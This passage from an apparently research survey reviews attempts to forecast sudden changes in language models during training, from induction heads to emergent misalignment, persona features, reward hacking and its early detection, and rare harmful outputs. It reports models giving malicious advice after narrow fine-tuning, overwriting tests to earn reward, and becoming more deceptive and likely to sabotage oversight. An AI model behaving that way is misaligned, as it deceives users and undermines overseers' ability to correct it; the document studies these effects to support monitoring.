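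Their method could also have missed heads that formed well before the ability, counting them only once the ability appeared. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task, and scored only the heads in that set. Before the model can do the task, there is hardly any performance to preserve, and they note that the sets found at such checkpoints generally mean little.

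The heads responsible for these abilities kept changing after the abilities had formed. Some heads that contribute to the task with years raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". This behaviour later weakened, but performance on the task did not. In the model with 160 million parameters, some heads took over functions from others while the overall method for choosing a name stayed the same. Someone monitoring a single head could therefore conclude that an ability is fading when another head has taken over its function. Measuring the function across all heads would avoid this mistake.

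Tigges and colleagues had one run per size, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from chance. *PolyPythias* has ten runs per size and finds consistent timing. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks improved mostly after step 1,000 at every size. The study also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal representations. These classifiers also began to improve at about step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. At this resolution, the linguistic information in the representations improved together with benchmark accuracy.

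This consistency contrasts with the varied timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, but they followed individual prompts, while *PolyPythias* averaged over many questions. *PolyPythias* also provides evidence that averages hide such differences. On two science benchmarks, overall accuracy was similar across runs, but agreement on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A map may therefore show when a model will become generally competent at a kind of question without showing when a given run will answer a particular one correctly.

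Individual predictions do not always vary this much. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues that tracked the loss on a million tokens of ordinary text across five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens changed suddenly, and did so at consistent points in different runs, so averaging can't be the only reason some transitions look regular.

Two of the fifty training runs in *PolyPythias*, both of models with 410 million parameters, ended with unusual accuracy. They were also the only two with sudden spikes in the loss. *PolyPythias* reports early signs of this instability in statistics of the parameters. These signs could help a developer rescue a failing run, but two cases are too few to estimate how often they would miss a failure, and they do not forecast new abilities.

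### Following features through training

Besides attention patterns, researchers also follow features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as part of a word or a phrase that links two sentences. Barez et al. report that studies by Inaba et al. and Ge et al. found that features for individual tokens and other surface properties form first, and that more abstract features, including some shared between languages, form later. This gives a rough order of development but doesn't show when in training each feature will form.

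Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tried to predict which features would last. They identified features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. They trained one autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. They treated features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if the features responded to the same tokens in similar ways.

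About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through, 73% of these features had appeared in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. The smaller model still predicted text badly at that point. Removing all the persistent features after training raised the loss by 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one. Removing a similar number of less persistent features raised it by 0.57 and 0.14, although the uncertainty ranges overlap for the smaller model.

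A simple statistical model used only features' responses at step 1,000 to predict which would persist. Given one feature that lasted and one that did not, it ranked the lasting one higher about 80% of the time in the smaller language model and 83% in the larger one. This is an unusually early internal prediction, but it concerns whether features persist, and Stecher and colleagues did not connect any of them to the arrival of an ability. They also tested the prediction on other features from the same runs, not on new runs.

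The features' early formation follows partly from how they were defined. A feature had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). One that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify, however important it became. The method is therefore unsuited to finding structures behind abilities that arrive late.

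A monitor that follows features also has to handle changes in how models represent them. In these models, the tokens that activated a lasting feature were largely settled by step 1,000, but the direction in which the feature influenced later computation kept changing for most of training. Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of change makes a detector trained at one checkpoint work less well at another. Developers would have to retrain the detector or match features again as training went on.

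### Comparing finished models

Few developers release checkpoints, so some researchers compare finished models of different sizes. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on problems in law, science, mathematics and programming. Among other things, Anderson measured how many independent directions are needed to describe 95% of the variation in the models' internal states. For law, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. Anderson calls this drop crystallisation and presents it as a phase transition. The number hardly changed for science (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both models.

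The comparison can't establish a transition because, as Anderson acknowledges, two sizes cannot distinguish a sharp change from a gradual one. The models also come from different releases, so differences between them may not be due to size. The measure describes the model's state only at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Three of the eight results are exactly 501, which suggests that the calculation may have reached a ceiling. If so, the true fall for law could be larger than reported, and the apparent lack of change in mathematics could be an artefact.

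Even if a change of this kind were reliable, we would not know whether it came before a new ability, because the study did not compare it with a jump in accuracy on the same problems. That comparison would require models of several intermediate sizes, trained on the same data, with measurements of both their internals and the accuracy of their answers. Pythia offers such a series, but its largest model has 12 billion parameters, and *PolyPythias* repeats the training runs only up to 410 million. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

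## Sudden behaviour changes in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The earlier sections mostly covered abilities, which language models largely acquire in pretraining. Dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter, deceive or cheat, depend more on the training that follows. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both stages are short compared with pretraining, so a harmful change could begin and finish between two routine evaluations.

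### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

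Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers in a single subject, it became more broadly misaligned as training went on. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries far less information than a written example. They therefore suspect that the model already had some representation of a misaligned character, which training could easily strengthen.

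The share of bad examples also mattered. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but in a programming dataset it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure code. On a transition map, the boundary on the data axis would therefore depend on the subject.

### A turn in the learned direction

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal transition behind this change. They reproduced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

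To make the internal change easy to follow, they used a very small adapter, which is a trainable correction added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, consists of two lists of numbers. One determines which internal activity the correction responds to, and the other gives the direction in which it pushes the model. Researchers can save this direction, v, throughout fine-tuning and check whether it suddenly turns. At step t, they compute the cosine of the angle between two differences:

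v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

The cosine is −1 if v moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. For example, if v moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in the adapter that accompanied the change to misaligned behaviour. This would make the adapter's turn a good marker of the change, but not necessarily a forecast of it. The formula for measuring the turn needs a checkpoint from five steps later, so an observer learns of the turn only after it has happened.

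The link between the turn and the behaviour may also be unreliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced emergent misalignment. The turn measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the misalignment scores. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

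The comparison is weakened because the spike came from a run with a single rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores cited alongside it came from a run with larger adapters throughout the model. Rao and colleagues do say that the turn measure was uninformative in both setups. They tested one model size, so their result doesn't rule out a reliable signal at other sizes, but developers would have little basis for trusting this one as an alarm.

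They also found that a superficial property of the training data can produce what looks like a change in the model's disposition. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the misaligned model, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Wang and colleagues had similarly removed almost all misalignment from GPT-4o in 35 steps, using about 120 examples of secure code. Anyone who maps how quickly models recover should therefore check that the good and bad examples differ only in the intended way.

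### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activity in terms of 2.1 million features, then proceeded in three steps:

1. They recorded how active each feature was on the test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
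2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment.
3. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether this restored good behaviour.

The researchers named the strongest of their final ten features the "toxic persona" feature because it normally activates on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is causal evidence that the feature affects misalignment, and there is no such evidence for the turn in the adapter.

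The rise in this feature's activity after fine-tuning also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. This result has limited value as a prediction because the researchers had chosen the feature using many of the same models and measured it after fine-tuning had finished, when a developer could also test the behaviour directly.

Their experiments with mixed data came closest to an early warning. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models trained on larger shares of bad data scored above zero. The feature therefore rose at a smaller share of bad data than misalignment did, but each share required a separate fine-tuned model, so the result doesn't show whether the feature would rise first within a single run. The models with 5% bad data never became misaligned on the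 test, so Howe's rules would count an alarm for them as false, although a developer who planned to add more data of the same kind might still want it.

In another case, the standard test may have missed a change in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. The model scored 0% on the test, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight than before.

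Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and fine-tuning was brief. They also did not test whether a threshold found in one model would work in a model of another size. For a larger model, developers would have to train a new sparse autoencoder and find the corresponding feature.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed a related signal, the persona vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), these directions form early in pretraining and then gradually stabilise. Vectors taken from early checkpoints can still steer the fully trained model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change how strongly a model expresses a persona it already has, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation of why narrow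 training has broad effects.

If the direction for a harmful trait forms early in pretraining even in models that go on to behave well, mapping when it forms gives no useful warning. A monitor would instead have to track the trait's strength during fine-tuning, and someone would have to establish how strong it can become before behaviour changes. The monitor described in the first section took this approach and had a median lead time of zero.

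### Warning signs of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in the grading to earn a high reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might overwrite the tests meant to check its code. Even if reward hacking is rare at first, it can quickly become common, because each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana and colleagues (2026) tried to predict behavioural change in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, answers are scored by a reward model, a separate network trained on people's judgements. According to Barez and colleagues, the study sorts the changes between successive checkpoints into four categories. In reward hacking, the reward rises while the quality of the answers, as human users would judge it, falls. In collapse, both fall. The other two categories are proxy under-alignment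 and disagreement between evaluators.

A statistical model then predicts later reward hacking from diagnostics recorded during training. These include how uncertain the reward model is, how far the language model has drifted from its earlier behaviour, and how varied its answers are. The predictions reach a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means the statistical model gives a randomly chosen case that led to reward hacking a higher risk than one that did not about 82% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

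An AUC of 0.82 still allows many errors when a developer sets a threshold for an alarm. If the risk scores for cases that did and didn't lead to hacking followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 36% of the cases that did. The AUC also doesn't measure how early the warning would come. The diagnostics come before the hacking they predict, so this result is closer to a forecast than the persona results are, but Barez and colleagues mention no test on a new model size.

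*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes a score, called PRIME, that gives advance warning of reward hacking. The score is the share of a set of reward-hacking examples on which a checkpoint meets a direct probe's criterion. Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of their answers but had a high PRIME score averaged a 37% hacking rate twenty steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of their answers but had a low score averaged only 25%. The score therefore gives developers information they could not get by counting current hacks, though these averages don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

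*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) detects hacking using gradients, which describe how an answer would change the model's parameters in training. This method revealed hacking before it became obvious in the model's written reasoning, but it didn't forecast the hacking, which had already begun. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated the rates of rare exploits from samples taken early in training. The trends perfectly separated the exploits that later emerged from those that didn't, but EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs.

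### Stages predicted by singular learning theory

All these signals depend on having seen the unwanted behaviour before. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) instead worked from theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss in the free-energy formula with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own. From this they predicted that regret would stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC would rise at each drop because the agent moves from a simple strategy to a more complex one.

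They tested this on a neural network that controls a mouse in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is larger if it gets there in fewer moves. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. Over 25 training runs with different random seeds, the agents typically passed through three phases:

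| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on a shortest path there | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Both predictions held. The second phase is also a simple example of a sudden change in an agent's disposition. If training stopped in this phase, the agent would have learned the wrong goal. It would still perform perfectly whenever the cheese was in the corner, so an evaluator who tested only those episodes could not distinguish it from an agent that seeks the cheese.

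Elliott and colleagues also varied how often the cheese was in the corner and how heavily the reward was discounted for each extra move, with 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 combinations. The first phase always began early. When the discount was smaller, the second phase began later, and in some settings the agents went straight from the first phase to the third. A map of these settings would therefore need to show which phases occur as well as when they begin.

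The theory predicted the direction of the changes before the experiment. The rise in the LLC was the more distinctive prediction, because other researchers had already observed learning in stages in reinforcement learning. The theory did not predict the training step at which either transition would occur. The LLC rose as regret fell, so it gave no advance warning, and the researchers identified the phases from the agent's behaviour. During the third phase, the LLC slowly declined while the behaviour stayed almost the same, so a monitor would also have to identify which changes in the LLC accompany a change in behaviour. All the agents had the same architecture, and nobody has shown that the phases would have the same timing or order in a larger network.

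### Forecasts for a different model

Two recent studies tested their predictions on models they hadn't used for fitting, but neither used internal signals. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a given model worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or flattery. An AI system read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often the problem had appeared in other fine-tuning runs and how prone the target model was to it before fine-tuning.

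Chen and colleagues fitted the method on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five most capable ones with new datasets, where its forecasts had an AUC of 0.80. It outperformed language models that were given a table of weaker models' results after fine-tuning on the same data, which suggests that the content of the data mattered more than a record of its effects on other models. The five test models were more capable but not always larger, and one had only 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues predicted only whether a problem would appear, not when, and they measured it with multiple-choice questions.

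In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted when reward hacking would begin at a new model size. They trained Qwen3 models to solve programming problems in environments with a known loophole, and defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. For each problem, their simulator tracks only the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else, and leaves out the network's internals. It learns from real runs how each batch of answers changes these probabilities.

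A simplified example shows why the onset can be abrupt. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time, and each update doubles the weight of hacking relative to everything else. The hacking rate rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, passing the halfway point at the fourth update. Starting from 1%, it would pass that point at the seventh. A tenfold lower starting rate therefore delays the onset by only three updates, while a change in training that halved the speed of growth could matter more. In the real experiments, a model with a higher initial hacking rate also sometimes took much longer to reach the onset.

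The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, using only the larger model's answers from before reinforcement learning. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Predicting five real runs of each recipe from five others gave a larger error, 23.5%, which shows how much the timing varies by chance.

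Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order in which the model saw the problems, then trained the model in that order. This delayed the onset by 96.6%, so a decision based on the forecast succeeded in a prospective test.

However, the large model was less than seven times the size of the small one, both trained on problems from the same pool, and the researchers already had a detector for the hack in those environments. If the large model found a way to cheat that the small model could not, the small model's runs would contain no examples from which the simulator could predict when that cheating would begin.

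## Forecasts made in advance and how they scored

Few researchers have committed to a forecast of a transition before training the networks that would test it. The reward-hacking simulator in the previous section passed such a test, but it did not use the network's internals. Howe made the most thorough attempt with internal signals, applying his scoring rules to 466 grokking runs and then to 118 runs of small language models.

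### Alarms for grokking

The grokking runs came from earlier experiments on transformers that learned modular arithmetic and simple networks that classified handwritten digits. In many of them, Howe had altered the training, for example by holding the weight norm fixed. These changes shifted the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100 and broke the usual link between weight norm and generalisation.

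Forecasting worked as long as the training recipe stayed the same. A rule that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, about 60% of the grokking delay. It raised no alarm in runs that had settled into the wrong structure. Howe then registered predictions for new runs, and the median lead time was 18,000 steps against a target of 5,200.

The same rule failed when he fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on the altered ones. It had kept false alarms low by relying on the weight norm, which no longer showed whether a network was about to generalise. An alarm based on the norm alone gave a median warning of zero steps. A probe of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that only looked close to generalising. A monitor tuned to avoid false alarms under one training recipe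 may therefore fail to warn of generalisation under another.

Howe recovered most of the lead by combining this probe with a range of norms at which earlier experiments suggested generalisation was possible. The combined alarm gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed no event. It worked because he already understood what the norm does in these networks. Thresholds fitted to one task, digits or arithmetic, did not work for the other.

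Two other results show that an unscored signal can mislead. In the arithmetic runs, no rule kept false alarms below 5%. Some of those networks had built the general mechanism but never generalised, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. Another probe, which needed no labelled data, had a lead of 34,200 steps in its first validation, then gave false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training.

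### Forecasting induction in each run

In the main language experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. The artificial language repeated earlier passages at varying distances, so a model could not copy by counting back a fixed number of tokens. Howe counted induction as present once a model's advantage from copying was at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A 2-nat advantage typically makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm went off when a previous-token head, the first part of the induction circuit, reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the preceding token.

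The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The law based on batch size and context length would give the same step for all 30 runs, whereas the alarm ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to then. A threshold on the training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best threshold after seeing the results.

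The small improvements in copying before the jump did not help predict when it would happen (correlation −0.03). Aoyama and colleagues' results had suggested that a smooth measure of the output would give nearly as much warning as the heads. In Howe's runs, such a measure could show that copying had begun to improve, but not which runs would jump first.

He used 15 of the 30 runs to set the width of the forecast range, which was 300 steps. The event fell inside the range in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, a single range would have to span 1,750 steps to cover the event in all 30 runs, which is nearly six times as wide.

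Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction, ten because their training data had no repetition and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. He had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition and to cause false alarms, but in this language those heads had no use apart from induction.

### New settings and a trap

Howe then froze the rule and trained new networks to test it:

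- *A wider network and less repetition*: the event fell inside the forecast range in 10 of 10 runs, with a median lead of 1,012 steps.
- *A different artificial language*: it fell inside the range in 9 of 10 runs, with a median lead of about 988 steps.

Each test also included three runs in which induction could not form, and none gave a false alarm. Ten runs alone are limited evidence, because a rule that was right only 70% of the time would get at least nine of ten right about 15% of the time. The same rule would get at least 19 of 20 right less than 1% of the time, so the two tests together are fairly strong evidence.

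Howe designed the next test to make the rule fail. He built a language in which the next token also depended on the one before the current token, so a previous-token head was useful whether or not the model learned induction. He predicted false alarms, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked, between steps 650 and 4,400.

He had also specified a fix beforehand, a new alarm that sounds only if the model is already copying slightly better at the same evaluation. An alarm based on slight copying alone misfired in two runs out of ten, but the combined alarm never did. In ten runs where induction formed, the combined alarm ranked the events perfectly and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. The most reliable alarm in the study therefore needs a behavioural measurement as well as an internal one. A transition map that marked only where previous-token heads form would have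 been wrong about induction in every blocked run.

The fixed lead of about 975 steps also turned out to depend on the recipe. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. When Howe compared 80 runs across all his settings, he found that the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the event. This gives

step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm,

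with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. He froze this version too and tested it at a new learning rate, where it was right in 5 of 5 runs.

This last success is weaker evidence than the earlier ones. A rule with a true hit rate of 70% would get five out of five about 17% of the time, and the range was wide, covering nearly every ratio seen in the 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, the rule puts the event between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a window roughly four fifths as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 runs. The version that holds across recipes therefore doesn't help much in predicting differences between seeds. It is more useful across recipes, where the timing of the event varied threefold. Howe cannot explain why the alarm comes at this fraction of the way to the event, though he suspects that induction has to compete with other things the network could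 be learning.

### The same order in public models

Howe also looked for the precursor in models that other people had trained. In a Pythia model, the previous-token score was 0.37 after 1.07 billion training tokens, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint he examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93. The batch-and-context law predicts that this rise starts at about 0.8 billion tokens, which is somewhat too early for this model.

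The previous-token head also formed before the model could copy in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first generation, the head had formed by 8 billion tokens and copying passed the threshold by 12 billion. In the second, the head was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, and the model could copy at 21 billion. These gaps partly reflect the spacing of the public checkpoints, so they are better evidence for the order than for the length of the lead. They also don't test forecasts for individual runs. All five Pythia series that Howe examined acquired induction at the same checkpoint.

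The evidence has other limits, most of which Howe states himself. It concerns one ability, whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out, and nearly all of it comes from two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. He is the only author, and he registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with an independent body. But he reports many failed predictions, including several that counted against his rule. He ran the work on a single consumer graphics card, so another group could repeat it cheaply.

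### How far the latest survey disagrees

In their November survey, Barez and colleagues were much less confident than Howe was in the July 2026 paper. They concluded that signals from inside a network need prospective tests before anyone can rely on them. They reported that researchers have matched changes in the local learning coefficient to known events after training had finished, but that nobody has used it to predict a transition before it happened. They singled out only memorisation as a clearly posed forecasting problem, and called forecasting for broader, safety-relevant abilities underdeveloped.

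The survey and Howe's paper conflict less than his title suggests. The survey finds that *nearly* all the evidence is retrospective, and Howe's blind tests are an exception. His tests don't affect the conclusion about the LLC, because his alarm measures attention instead. The experiments on singular learning theory described earlier are also consistent with that conclusion. Researchers predicted which mechanism would form or whether the LLC would rise in some of them, but never the training step at which a change would happen.

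They differ more on how much to expect from internal signals in general. Howe ran the prospective test that the survey asks for, but only for one signal. He could do so because Olsson and colleagues had already analysed trained models and shown how induction works, so retrospective studies may be a necessary first stage. Barez and colleagues cite syntactic attention in BERT and the circuits for factual recall as evidence that an internal change can come before the behavioural one. Either would be a natural signal to test next. The test would require fixing a threshold from the existing runs, then training models from new seeds, along with some in which the ability cannot form.

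### Forecasts that need no internal map

Other researchers forecast abilities from outputs alone, and an internal map is worth the effort only if it improves on their methods. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the hardest case, in which every available model still scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes scores start to rise in weaker pretrained models, and that more fine-tuning examples shift this point to even weaker ones.

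They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below some value E, then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

With D fine-tuning examples, the turning point follows

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The forecast comes from fitting a curve to many fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model, then extending it down to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The extended curve gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

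Snell and colleagues fitted this law to models with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The prediction for the MMLU exam used models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The gap was 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for everyday knowledge. The larger models already existed, so these were held-out tests, not forecasts made in advance.

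They also made one real forecast, on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test. They count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 of the true loss. By their own conversion, a drop of 0.15 in loss corresponds to increasing LLaMA 2 from 70 to 325 billion parameters, so at that scale a prediction could count as successful and still be wrong about the model's size by more than a factor of two.

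Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead measured abilities that look absent. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will score zero on an ordinary test. They let small models keep trying until an answer passed, up to about 100,000 times, and estimated the success rate from the number of attempts. For many tasks it followed

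success rate = exp(−c × N^−α),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. This is the same kind of curve that made exact-match scores appear to jump.

From models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it:

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first training dataset | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
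| Programming, second training dataset | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.31% | 0.26% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the best of these figures. The larger model had just 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used for fitting, or about 2.6 times the training computation. All four success rates were still low, so the forecasts covered the start of the rise and not its steepest part.

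On five of eight unusual in-context learning tasks, success grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted as models became larger. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a mechanism that improves slowly at first can overtake the one that dominates in small models. A forecast from a curve fitted to the first mechanism would then be too low, and there would be no sign of this in the scores. They tested this explanation only by showing that a two-mechanism curve fits better. If it is right, looking inside the network could improve a forecast that would be wrong if based on outputs alone.

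### Individual passages and rare answers

Even when average performance is predictable, single cases may not be. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked which training passages a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would be able to recite. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted it as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then used smaller models, and earlier checkpoints of the large one, as predictors:

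| Predictor | Share of the large model's memorised passages that it found | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 70-million-parameter model | 20% | 96% |
| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 55% | 93% |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | 80% | 88% |
| Large model, 16% of the way through training | 50% | 92% |
| Large model, 72% of the way through | 81% | 92% |
| Large model, 86% of the way through | 92% | 94% |

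The large model will almost certainly memorize any passage that a small model recites. But a developer who wants to keep private data out of the model needs to find every passage it will memorize, and the predictors that use little compute miss most of them. Biderman and colleagues call their results largely negative. They compared models that already existed, so this test was also retrospective.

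Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast a different kind of emergence, in which the model stays the same but a harmful answer too rare to appear in testing eventually appears once millions of people use it. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model will give a harmful answer, then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries n. Over the riskiest queries, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger n.

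Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁶) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁴) chance. A test of 1,000 queries would probably find nothing. But the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the chance is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

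Jones and colleagues predicted the risk among 90,000 queries about dangerous substances from a sample of 900, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. In a broader set of forecasts the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases. They simulated deployment with held-out queries from the same source and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, as people trying to misuse a model would. Estimating such small probabilities also takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the amount needed by steering the model towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering afterwards.

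### A trend in place of a threshold

The best-known forecast of general progress is based on the length of tasks that models can complete, rather than on their internals or individual abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that pace continued, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year.

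In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that pace gives an informal forecast of about seven hours for November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, so the forecast correctly predicted growth but greatly underestimated its speed, although the tasks had changed in between.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long humans take changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current pace would shift the date of any given horizon by about four months. That error is small enough for a rough forecast of when models will handle month-long projects. But the trend can't be used to predict which new abilities or dispositions those models will have, or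 when in a training run these will appear.

The methods compare as follows:

| Source | What it forecasts | Needs internals? | Lead | Tested in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe | Step at which one run learns induction | Yes, plus a behavioural check in some languages | About 16% of the steps before the event | Yes, in three blind tests |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which a score rises above chance | No, but it requires fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | No, the larger models existed |
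| Hu and colleagues | Success rate of a larger model | No | About 2.6 times the computation | Yes, for one model size |
| Biderman and colleagues | Which passages a model memorises | No | Little, since cheap predictors miss most passages | No |
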